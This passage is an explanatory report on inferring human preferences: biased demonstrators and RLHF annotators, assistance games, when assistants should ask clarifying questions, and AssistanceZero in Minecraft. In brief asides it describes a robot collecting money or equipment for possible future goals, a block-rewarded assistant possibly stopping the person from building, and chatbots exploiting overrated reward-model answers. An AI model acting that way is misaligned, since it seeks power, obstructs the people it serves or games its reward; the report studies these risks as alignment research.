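People's biases don't always make their preferences harder to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with a range of biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and gave the machine the correct model of each bias. In small random environments, all but one of the biases could, at the right strength, reveal more about the reward than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

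A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two other cars, however much they care about speed. A short-sighted driver merges only if they don't care much about speed, and otherwise leaves the road to overtake. The machine can therefore tell from the manoeuvre whether a short-sighted driver cares much about speed, but it can't tell this for a driver who plans well ahead. It had to infer which of four possible reward functions the driver had. It typically gave the true one a probability of 0.50 (a geometric mean) when the driver planned three steps ahead, but only 0.25, no better than a blind guess, when the driver planned seven steps ahead.

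The machine benefits from biased behaviour only if it knows about the bias. When it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to plan for. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

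Chan and colleagues found that a rough description of the person's bias often helped a good deal. A machine given the type of bias but not its strength usually inferred the reward better than one that modeled the person as Boltzmann-rational. So did a machine that modeled a person with a steep discount rate as having a short planning horizon, or the reverse. The people were simulated, and real people mix several biases, so it's unclear how close a description would need to be in practice.

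### Biased comparisons in RLHF

RLHF relies on the Boltzmann formula too, so it has the same weaknesses. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) looks at annotators who misjudge the system they are helping to train. Suppose an annotator compares two clips, one of a car on a short road along a cliff and one of a car on a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but the inland road is better for a car that will still make mistakes after training.

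In their model, annotators judge each action by how well things would go if the agent then behaved as they imagine it would. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and a risky one leads to a choice between moves worth 1 and −1. An annotator who imagines a perfect agent values the risky action at 1 and, with β = 1, prefers it to the safe one 73% of the time. If the trained agent will choose the bad move 60% of the time, the risky action is worth −0.2, and an annotator who knew this would prefer it only 45% of the time.

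Dandekar and colleagues confirmed in a study with human participants that such beliefs affect preferences, and that simple priming can change them. In their simulations, annotators who assumed a perfect agent often produced a worse policy. Ideally, annotators would have in mind the best policy that training on their comparisons could achieve, but this is hard to know in advance.

Other mistakes come from the annotators' own reasoning. In a well-known experiment, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most then judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist activist than to be a bank teller, which can't be true. Boltzmann rationality can't account for this error because it assumes people choose the better answer most often. Changing β for all the labels doesn't help, because that only rescales the reward.

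Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each label its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment k was 30 and t was 0.4, so β is 0.998 when D is 0.2 and 0.002 when D is 0.6. In effect the formula switches suspicious labels off. Suppose three annotators prefer a biased answer, with D = 0.6, and one prefers the correct answer, with D = 0.2. With β fixed at 1, the best-fitting reward model scores the biased answer higher by about 1.1. With the adjusted values, it scores the correct answer higher by about 5.6.

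Horter and colleagues tested the method with simulated annotators on questions covering 29 biases. Before fine-tuning, the language model they trained answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On a smaller dataset with 21 test questions, basing β on the chosen answer gave 54.6% correct answers, compared with 9.4% when β was based on the question alone. The chosen answer matters because some people avoid the trap in a tricky question, and their labels are especially useful.

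The results depend heavily on the judge. For the 21 biases it could detect with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the share was at most one point higher. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from information the judge already had about the right answers. The researchers could check the judge because every question had a textbook answer, but they couldn't do this for a question like how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who has asked for honest criticism.

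## How should a machine act while it is unsure of the reward?

When the kitchen robot had to act at once and could learn nothing more, it behaved exactly as if it were certain that the true reward function was the average of the possible ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in 2016 that the same holds for any robot that first learns from a person, then works alone and maximises expected reward. The proof needs only one line. For any policy,

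Σ P(θ) × (expected total reward under θ) = expected total of Σ P(θ) × R(s, a; θ)

because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. An uncertain robot maximises the left side. A robot that was certain of the average reward function would maximise the right side, so the same policy is best for both.

A robot that maximizes expected reward isn't especially cautious. If an action is equally likely to be worth 100 or −90, the robot will go ahead, just as it would for a certain gain of 5. Uncertainty changes what the robot does only if the designer makes it averse to risk or if more evidence can still arrive.

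The robot in "Inverse Reward Design" avoided risk by planning for the worst reward function among its samples. On the podcast TalkRL, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah mentions a milder rule, maximising the fifth percentile of the reward. In the kitchen example, after the owner has reached for the coffee tin once, there is still a 10% chance that they want tea, so the robot boils the kettle under either rule. A second sighting lowers that chance to about 1%, and the fifth-percentile robot makes coffee. The worst-case robot goes on boiling the kettle for ever, because the probability of tea never quite reaches zero. In "Learning to Be Cautious" (2021), the machine also plans for the worst few of a set of sampled reward functions. In one task, it could either label a handwritten digit or ask for help.

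### The assistance game

In an assistance game, the machine can get more evidence about θ from a person who knows it and is still around. The table gives the definition by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and their example of a person and a robot who make office supplies.

| Part of the game | Meaning | In the office-supplies example |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | The person's stock of paperclips and staples, and whose turn it is |
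| Aᴴ | The human's actions | Make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips |
| Aᴿ | The robot's actions | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | The chance of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The new items join the stock and the turn passes |
| Θ | The possible values of θ | All numbers from 0 to 1 |
| R | The reward that both players share, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
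| P₀ | The prior over starting states and θ | No stock, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | 1, so later items count in full |

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from a prior that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step both players choose actions, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The robot can base its choices only on the states and actions it has seen, not on the rewards, which would often reveal θ. Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, since a better-informed robot earns more for both, though the definition doesn't reward teaching or learning directly.

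An optimal solution is a pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. When two players have different information, finding such a pair is usually extremely hard, and the time it takes can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Assistance games are easier because the players' information differs only in θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule for what to do under each possible θ. The human applies the rule to the true θ. The coordinator then sees the human's action and updates its probabilities over θ. This turns the game into a single-agent POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state. With 100 world states and ten possible reward functions, the POMDP has 1,000 states. The robot can act optimally using only the current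 state and its current probabilities over θ, so it doesn't have to remember the whole history of the game.

The POMDP can still be very hard to solve. If the human has five actions and there are ten possible reward functions, the coordinator must choose among 5¹⁰ rules at every step, which is nearly ten million. The reduction also assumes that someone could program the human as well as the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is infeasible, so the optimal pair of policies shows the best the two could do with perfect coordination. A designer who wants a working robot can instead assume a fixed model of how the human behaves. The person's behaviour then becomes part of the environment, and the robot has its own POMDP to solve.

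### Paperclips and staples

In the office-supplies example, the human takes one turn and then the robot takes one. Someone working alone would make two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. They would make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5.

Suppose the robot expects this. When it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It can't learn any more, so it acts on the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. Similarly, when it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because together these are worth 50, while 90 of either item would be worth only 45.

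A person who foresees these responses will compare three totals:

- two staples lead to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ);
- one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51;
- two paperclips lead to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ.

Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 is more than 92(1 − θ), or when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). It beats making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). The person should therefore make one of each when θ is between these values. The figures for θ = 0.49 are as follows.

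| The human makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn to gain 4.1 from the robot's. The robot has no reason to change its responses once it accounts for this. When the person chooses one of each, the robot now infers that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, with an average of 0.5, so 50 of each is still best.

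Most people in this game have a clear preference, which an ordinary demonstration conveys well enough, so teaching raises the total, averaged over all values of θ, only from 69 to 69.27. But telling the robot the exact value of θ would raise it only to 69.28, so the person's choice among three actions conveys nearly everything the robot can use.

Most of the methods in this report assume that people act roughly as well as they can for their own reward and ignore whoever is watching. The example conflicts with this assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break it, because a person who knows that a robot is learning from them can often do better by teaching the robot.

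They tested the idea in 2016 with simulated people on a grid. A person steered a robot for the first half of each run, and the robot then started from a random square and steered itself. The reward depended on how near the robot was to each of several points, 3 in some runs and 10 in others. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. An instructive demonstrator chose a route τ to maximise

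(reward of τ) − η × (squared distance between the features of τ and the average features the robot would expect under the true θ)

where the features measure closeness to the points and η sets how much the person cares about teaching. In the paper's illustration, this person visited both areas of high reward instead of only the better one.

Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better with the instructive demonstrator on every measure, including regret. It also learned best when it assumed moderate noise in the demonstrations, because many reward functions share the same best route. But unlike most real users, the simulated teachers knew the robot's learning method.

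### Learning and acting in one plan

A designer could also build a robot from two separate modules, one that works out what the person wants and another that acts on the result. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper led by Rohin Shah, calls this *reward learning* and compares it with *assistance*, in which a single policy does both jobs. In the TalkRL interview, Shah explains the difference with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. Alice is at the office and can't answer questions, and the robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot should make it, ask Alice about the filling when she gets back, and then finish the pie.

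As an invented example, suppose the right pie is worth 9, a wrong one is worth 0, and every hour that Alice waits for her pie after getting home subtracts 1 from the reward. She will be home in two hours. The crust takes an hour to make, and filling and baking take another. A robot that guesses the filling has the pie ready when she arrives, but it is right only a third of the time, so its expected reward is 3. A robot that learns her preference before doing anything else keeps her waiting two hours and earns 7. A robot that makes the crust first keeps her waiting only one hour and earns 8.

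Shah says that alternating between the two modules, for example with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't work either. The acting module still plans as if no more evidence will arrive, so it could finish the crust and immediately guess a filling. Reward learning is the special case of assistance in which all the communication happens before the robot starts work.

A robot with a single policy can also help while it is still learning. It might start with the dirty dishes, which Alice almost certainly wants washed, and fetch a mixing bowl when it sees her collecting ingredients. It can also skip questions whose answers are unlikely to affect what it does, such as what colour Alice would paint her house. A module whose only job is to learn θ has reason to ask such questions, because the answers are part of her reward function.

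Making the crust is a good step whichever pie Alice wants. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a game in which this kind of preparation is all the robot can do at first. In a *delayed specification* assistance game, the robot learns nothing about the reward function before some time t, and then learns it completely. If the rewards before t don't matter, the robot should head for the state s with the highest value of

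Σ P(θ) × V*(s; θ)

where V*(s; θ) is the most the robot could earn from s onwards if it knew θ. This favours states that leave many options open. Usually that is sensible, but it could also lead a robot to collect money or equipment on the chance that the person will turn out to want something expensive.

### When is a question worth asking?

The same reasoning puts a value on an answer. If a person's answer would reveal θ, the robot gains

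Σ P(θ) × (best reward under θ) − (best expected reward without the answer)

In the kitchen, a robot that knows what its owner wants earns a reward of 10. A robot with no evidence can expect 4 from boiling the kettle, so an answer to "Coffee or tea?" would raise its expected reward by 6. Once the owner has reached for the coffee tin, the robot can expect 8, and an answer would add only 2. If interrupting the owner reduces the reward by 3, the robot should ask before the owner reaches for the tin but not afterwards.

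*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to assistants based on large language models. Its assistant, REVOIR, uses a language model to list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

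Many earlier methods chose the question that would reduce uncertainty the most. For a robot making Alice's breakfast, asking which of 16 colours she would paint her house has no value, but it scores four times as high by this standard as asking "Coffee or tea?", because the answer settles four bits of uncertainty instead of one.

On a test of planning household tasks to suit a user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did around 6% better than an assistant that always asked. Language models simulated the users, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the assistant's internal model of the user different from the simulated user it talked to.

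They also consider users who can correct the assistant after it has acted. Suppose the kitchen robot's owner can hand back a wrong drink, so that a mistake lowers the reward by 1 instead of ruining breakfast, and that asking a question also lowers it by 1. Asking first earns 10 − 1 = 9. Guessing earns 10 half the time and 9 the other half, for an average of 9.5, so the robot should guess. REVOIR likewise found that questions often brought no benefit when the penalty for a correction was small.

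General-purpose reasoning models didn't adapt this way, and they asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. Chatbot training may partly explain this. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues argue in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that RLHF discourages assistants from asking clarifying questions and from staying uncertain about what the user wants.

### When no action can change the robot's mind

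A robot that can't ask what a person wants has to infer it from what the person does, and sometimes no action the person can take makes it clear enough. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Lazarski and Fisac, gives an example in which a person and a robot have stacked one block on another and each will add one more, with the person going first. The person wants either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1. Let b be the robot's prior probability that the person wants shape A.

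The robot assumes that the person acts as if they were working alone. Someone who wants shape A must then put their block at the side. Someone who wants shape B can add the two blocks in either order, so they start at the side half the time. If the person puts a block at the side, the robot's posterior for shape A is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the highest probability the robot will assign to shape A after one action, even if it assumes the person is perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fisac call it an *inference ceiling*. The robot adds its own block at the side only if the posterior is above one half, which requires b to be above 1/3.

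With b = 0.2, for instance, the ceiling is 0.33. If the person puts their block at the side, the robot still treats shape B as more likely and puts its block on top. If the person puts their block on top, the robot becomes certain of shape B and puts its own at the side. Either way they end up with shape B, so a person who wants shape A can't correct the robot at this step, even though it follows Bayes' rule correctly and is uncertain about the reward.

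The ceiling disappears if the robot treats the person's action as a deliberate signal. A person who wants shape B and understands how the robot learns would put the first block on top, because that removes all doubt. A person who puts it at the side must therefore want shape A. Lazarski and Fisac derive this by starting with a person who acts as if alone and a robot that learns from this person but sometimes makes mistakes. They then work out how a second person would act if they anticipated that robot's responses, and build the real robot to interpret the second person's actions.

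The argument depends on the imagined robot making mistakes. With b = 0.2 and moderate noise in the robot's choices (β = 1), someone who wants shape B can expect a reward of 1.76 if they start on top and 1.32 if they start at the side. If the imagined robot never made mistakes, it would complete shape B after either move, and the person would have no reason to prefer one move over the other.

Full certainty also requires a perfectly reliable person. If the person's choices are noisy, with β = 1, a block at the side raises the real robot's belief in shape A only from 0.2 to 0.31, which isn't enough to change what it does. With β = 5, the belief rises to 0.71.

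Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in games they call *action-separable*. In these games, a signalling person has, for every goal, at least one best action that isn't a best action for any other goal. The pair must also be able to earn as much reward with signalling as they would if the robot had known the goal from the start. The block game meets both conditions. The office-supplies game meets neither, because it has infinitely many values of θ but only three human actions, and a person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 in reward to send the right signal.

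### What if the person isn't signalling?

Critics object that this approach depends on people meaning their actions as signals. Someone who wants shape B may put the first block at the side without thinking about the robot. A robot that looks for signals will then be certain that the person wants shape A and will put its own block in the wrong place. The average rewards below are for b = 0.2 and a person who makes no mistakes.

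| | Robot that assumes the person acts as if alone | Robot that assumes the person is signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts as if alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Person signals | 1.6 | 2 |

Looking for signals is worthwhile here only if the person is more likely than not to be sending them. The mistake is also worse in one respect, because this robot becomes certain of the wrong goal, while the other robot's belief in shape A stays at 0.33.

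Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that looks for signals responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the block game, a person who wants shape B and gets shape A can learn to start on top next time. With the other robot, a person who wants shape A can't learn a better move, because neither move works. This is a good reason to prefer the robot that looks for signals for repeated tasks with small stakes. The reason is weaker when the first mistake is serious, or when many people each use the robot once.

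In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how a person and a robot would come to agree on what actions mean. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds together. In each round the person has a preference, but the assistant sees only the person's action before choosing its own. The paper defines *assistance regret* as the gap between what the pair earns over all the rounds and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this repeated game.

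## Can assistance games be solved for realistic tasks?

The games in the last section were small enough to solve on paper. In a larger game, the machine has to plan over its own possible beliefs as well as states of the world, because its best action now depends on what it might learn later. A kitchen robot with two hypotheses about its owner can represent its beliefs with one number, the probability that the owner wants coffee. With ten hypotheses it needs nine numbers, and its plan has to cover every combination that the owner's behaviour could produce. If the owner has ten possible actions at each step, six steps allow a million sequences, each of which could leave the robot with different beliefs. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, researchers have found a method exponentially faster than the original reduction to a POMDP, but it is still too slow to run while a robot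 is working.

The machine also needs a model that predicts how people will respond to what it does. Laidlaw and colleagues report that, because of these two obstacles, earlier studies mostly kept to about ten possible reward functions, small two-dimensional grids and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Their 2025 paper introduces AssistanceZero, a method for much larger games.

### Building houses in Minecraft

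In their test, a person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each containing one of ten block types (counting air). A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The person sees a blueprint of the house, but the assistant doesn't. The blueprints come from houses that people built for an earlier study, and the researchers set some aside for testing. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints.

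An action that brings the structure one step closer to the blueprint is worth 1, and one that moves it a step further away is worth −1. Suppose the assistant estimates a 70% chance that the blueprint has stone at some empty location. Placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chance were 30%, the expected reward would be −0.4, and the assistant should wait and watch. Some jobs, like digging the foundation, require very little knowledge of the blueprint, while decorations require a lot.

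Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. The assistant built none of the house. Its reward depended partly on the person's actions, and it sometimes received −1 even for a sensible guess about a block. Early in training, it mainly learned that placing and breaking blocks usually went badly, so it ended up doing almost nothing. The best of many variants, which was rewarded only for its own blocks, built 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant this way could be dangerous, because it might stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

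AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Given everything that has happened so far, the AssistanceZero network produces:

- a probability for each action the assistant might take next;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- a probability for each block type at each location in the blueprint;
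- a probability for each action the person might take next.

The block probabilities are the assistant's beliefs about θ. A list of 10⁴⁰⁰ probabilities would be too long to produce, so the network produces ten for each of the 1,100 locations. This loses some information, because the network can represent that each block in a wall is equally likely to be stone or wood, but not that the wall will be all stone or all wood.

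To choose an action, the assistant simulates possible futures. It picks a promising action for itself, draws a human action from its predictions and works out how the structure would change. It then estimates the reward by averaging over the possible blueprints. For the person's simulated action, it uses the beliefs it would have after seeing that action, since people tend to place blocks where the blueprint calls for them. Its own action reveals nothing about the blueprint, so it uses its earlier beliefs for that. When it reaches a situation it hasn't tried before, it uses the network's estimate instead of simulating the rest of the game. The search returns more often to actions that have gone well in simulation, and the assistant favours the ones it has simulated most.

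After each batch of games, training adjusts the network so that its action probabilities match the results of the search. It also brings the other outputs closer to the real blueprint, the person's actual actions and the reward that followed.

### Where the simulated people came from

Training takes far more games than real people could play, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to simulate the person. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with an experienced player helping, and compared eight models of human behaviour. Some maximised reward, some imitated the recordings, and some combined imitation with a search for actions that bring reward.

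| Human model | Error in predicting real people's actions (lower is better) | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, with tree search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with tree search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built far faster than people, and assistants trained with them did worst when paired with other human models. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The combined model came closest to people overall, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their final assistant.

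They compared this assistant with two others. The pretrained assistant learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games with the blueprint removed, much as code-completion tools learn from existing programs. The fine-tuned assistant was the pretrained one trained further to imitate the experienced helper, which resembles the first stage of training a chatbot. The table gives averages for games with the combined human model.

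| Assistant | House finished | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house five times. The first was for practice. In the other four, they worked alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it broke the other wrong ones.

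The comparison leaves out full RLHF, because it is hard to judge whether a single step left is better than a step up. The fine-tuned assistant also learned from only nine sessions of expert help. And the task avoids most of the difficulties discussed in earlier sections, since the researchers gave each person a blueprint and nobody had to work out what the person really wanted. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a huge number of possible goals doesn't by itself make an assistance game unsolvable, provided the goals have a structure a network can learn.

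### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of good performance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove one for their simpler game, in which each round consists of one human action and one reply. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, even this game has about 30 billion pairs of policies, because there are 5¹⁰ ways to assign human actions to preferences and 5⁵ ways to assign replies to human actions.

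Their algorithms avoid searching through all of these. They treat the assistant's policy as a set of action pairs, such as "if the owner reaches for the tin, make coffee". The person can use whichever pair best suits their preference. Adding another pair never hurts, but it helps less if the set already contains a good one for the same preference. This property of diminishing returns is called *submodularity*, and efficient approximation methods exist for problems that have it.

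With these methods, the average reward per round approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the average reward of the best fixed pair of policies. The average shortfall below that level shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/4) over T rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on a code for the person to signal a new policy through a sequence of actions, the shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

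Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every such game unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that RP = NP, which would give fast randomised solutions to a huge class of problems that seem hard. This result concerns the worst case, and particular games can be much easier, like the block game in the last section.

The guarantee also requires the person to follow an algorithm that works out policies for both players and rarely changes them. Few users would do that. The assistant's task is less demanding, but the assistant sees the reward after each round, which the robot in the original assistance game could not. It keeps a separate record for each human action and learns which reply brings the most reward, without having to work out what the person prefers.

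### Helping without inferring the objective

*Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) describes a helper that sees only the person's actions, not their objective or any rewards. A poster on the same work (Isa, 2026) gives the example of an exoskeleton that assists walking. The wearer adapts their movements to reduce effort, which the device can't measure.

The helper commits to a simple rule that ties its action to the person's, waits for the person to adapt, and then applies a different rule from the new position. As an invented example, let x be a change in the wearer's stride, u the push from the device, and x² + (u − 3)² the effort. The effort starts at 9, with x and u both 0. The device first matches its push to the change in stride, u = x. The wearer finds that x = 1.5 is easiest, which lowers the effort to 4.5. From this point, the device switches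 to a rule that reduces the push as x increases, u = 1.5 − (x − 1.5). Now x = 0 is easiest, which makes u = 3 and the effort 0.

The wearer can always keep the same stride and get the same push, so someone who adapts fully never ends up worse off after a change of rule. Isa and colleagues prove that each change shrinks the gap to the lowest possible effort by a constant factor if effort varies smoothly, its slope is steep wherever effort is far above the minimum, and the rules let the pair move in useful directions. If the person adapts noisily, some error remains. The method also worked consistently in an experiment with 80 people and in a simulation where a learning program had to balance a pole on a cart.

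So inference isn't always necessary. A person can try a hundred slightly different strides in an afternoon, and a bad one does little harm. The method is much less suitable for choosing a kitchen extension or an operation, where people can't keep adapting until the result feels right. The method also finds a good way for the device to push during this kind of walking, but it doesn't produce a reward function that the device could use to plan for stairs.

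Another way to avoid inference is to help people keep control of what happens. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase a person's ability to reach the states they want, and tests them in the cooking game Overcooked. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a similar idea to programming, training an assistant to write the predictable code and leave the design decisions to the programmer. In the kitchen example, the assistant would boil the kettle and let the owner make the drink. That is often enough, but not if the owner wants coffee ready when they come downstairs.

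### Goals in ordinary language

In a conversation, unlike in the Minecraft game, nobody can list all the possible goals in advance. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) define an *open-universe assistance game*, which replaces θ with a set of goals written in ordinary language that can change during the conversation. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", refine this to "vanilla cake for 12" and later add "no dairy". The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies.

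Exact inference is impossible here, so their method, GOOD, uses a language model for each step. The model proposes several sets of goals, removes those that no longer fit, and compares the rest in pairs to judge which is more likely. The assistant acts on sets that win most of their comparisons, provided there have been enough to trust the result. It can use the less certain sets to decide what to talk about next.

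On 30 multiple-choice questions, this ranking always found the correct goal when given 20 candidates that included it. Asking the model directly for the most likely goal or for probabilities succeeded 56–63% of the time. But when the model had to produce the candidates itself, the ranking method got only 33% right, slightly less than the 37% for a model that answered from the full question. Ranking can't find a goal that isn't among the candidates, which is the old problem of a prior that leaves out the truth.

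Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and two kinds of programming task. In each, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that used only the conversation or a summary of it, but used somewhat more computation. Language models scored most of these results. A designer would also have to know in advance which version to use.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

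A simpler change keeps the usual RLHF process but restores some of the uncertainty that a single best-fit reward model discards. Designers can train an *ensemble*, several reward models that learn from the same comparisons but start from different random settings. They then reward the chatbot according to

average score − k × spread of the scores

where k sets how heavily disagreement counts. Suppose four models score a familiar answer at 1.9, 2, 2 and 2.1, and a strange one at 6, 4, 1 and 1 (these numbers are invented). The strange answer has the higher average, 3 compared with 2. Its spread, measured by the standard deviation, is about 2.1, so with k = 1 its score falls to 0.9, while the familiar answer keeps 1.9. A *Bayesian reward model* works similarly, but gets the spread from a posterior over the weights of one network.

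The penalty matters because training a chatbot against a reward model tends to produce answers that the model overrates. Disagreement among the ensemble members gives some warning of this when they make different mistakes, but if they all learned the same mistake from biased annotators, they will agree and the penalty will be small. The penalty also makes the chatbot more cautious without giving it a reason to find out what a particular user wants. To give it that reason, the training has to let the chatbot ask the user and benefit from the answer.

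### Learning to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how assistance games might work for language models. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be θ. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Several projects in 2026 used parts of this setup. *IntentRL* (2026), for example, treats the conversation before a long research task as a POMDP whose hidden state is what the user wants. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains two small language models with a simulated user who knows the intended question.

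The best evidence from real users so far comes from M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They break a detailed description of an image into individual details and hide some of them. A language model turns the rest into a short, natural request. The assistant then questions a simulated user, who has the full description but answers only what it asks. Afterward, the assistant writes instructions for an image generator, and its reward is the share of the hidden details that these instructions recover. Some simulated users lose patience sooner than others, so the assistant has good reason to ask about the important details first.

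M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, in this way. In a preregistered study, 76 people completed 456 sessions in which they tried to reproduce reference images. With the trained assistant, they matched the images significantly better than with the original model, answered significantly fewer questions, and spent less time. Training with simulated users therefore also helped real users, at least on a task where a reference image defines what the person wants.

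REVOIR, the assistant from the last section that weighs the value of each question, needs no such training. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that it did about as well on household tasks as an assistant that always asked, with 11 times fewer questions, even without examples of other users' preferences. But it looks only one step ahead, so it can undervalue a question that mainly helps it ask a better one later.

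Scoring only final answers can hide bad questioning. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, built a benchmark from more than 6,600 ambiguous requests. It scores whole conversations and penalizes long messages, useless questions and questions asked after the user's meaning is already clear. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how efficiently they asked questions and when they stopped. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that, once models have learned to clarify, answering well afterwards remains the bottleneck.

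### Does the trained network represent uncertainty?

Even if training in an assistance game produces a helpful assistant, the trained network may not represent any uncertainty about what people want. Training selects network weights that score well on the training tasks, and very different networks can do that. One network might consider several things the user could mean and ask a question when those meanings call for different actions. Another might have learned that asking a question usually helps when a request is short. The two could behave identically in training but differ when a long, detailed request has a second meaning that would be disastrous to miss. The mathematics of assistance games describes what an optimal assistant would do, and a trained network only approximates that behaviour in the situations it was trained on.

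One reply is to build the beliefs into the system. AssistanceZero has a separate output for the blueprint, which researchers can check against the real one, and the tree search uses it to plan. But when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and used only the network's action probabilities, the assistant did just as well. In that mode, the blueprint predictions no longer feed directly into its choices, so correct predictions don't prove that it acts on them. (It does depend on what it has seen, since a version without memory of earlier steps built essentially none of the house.)

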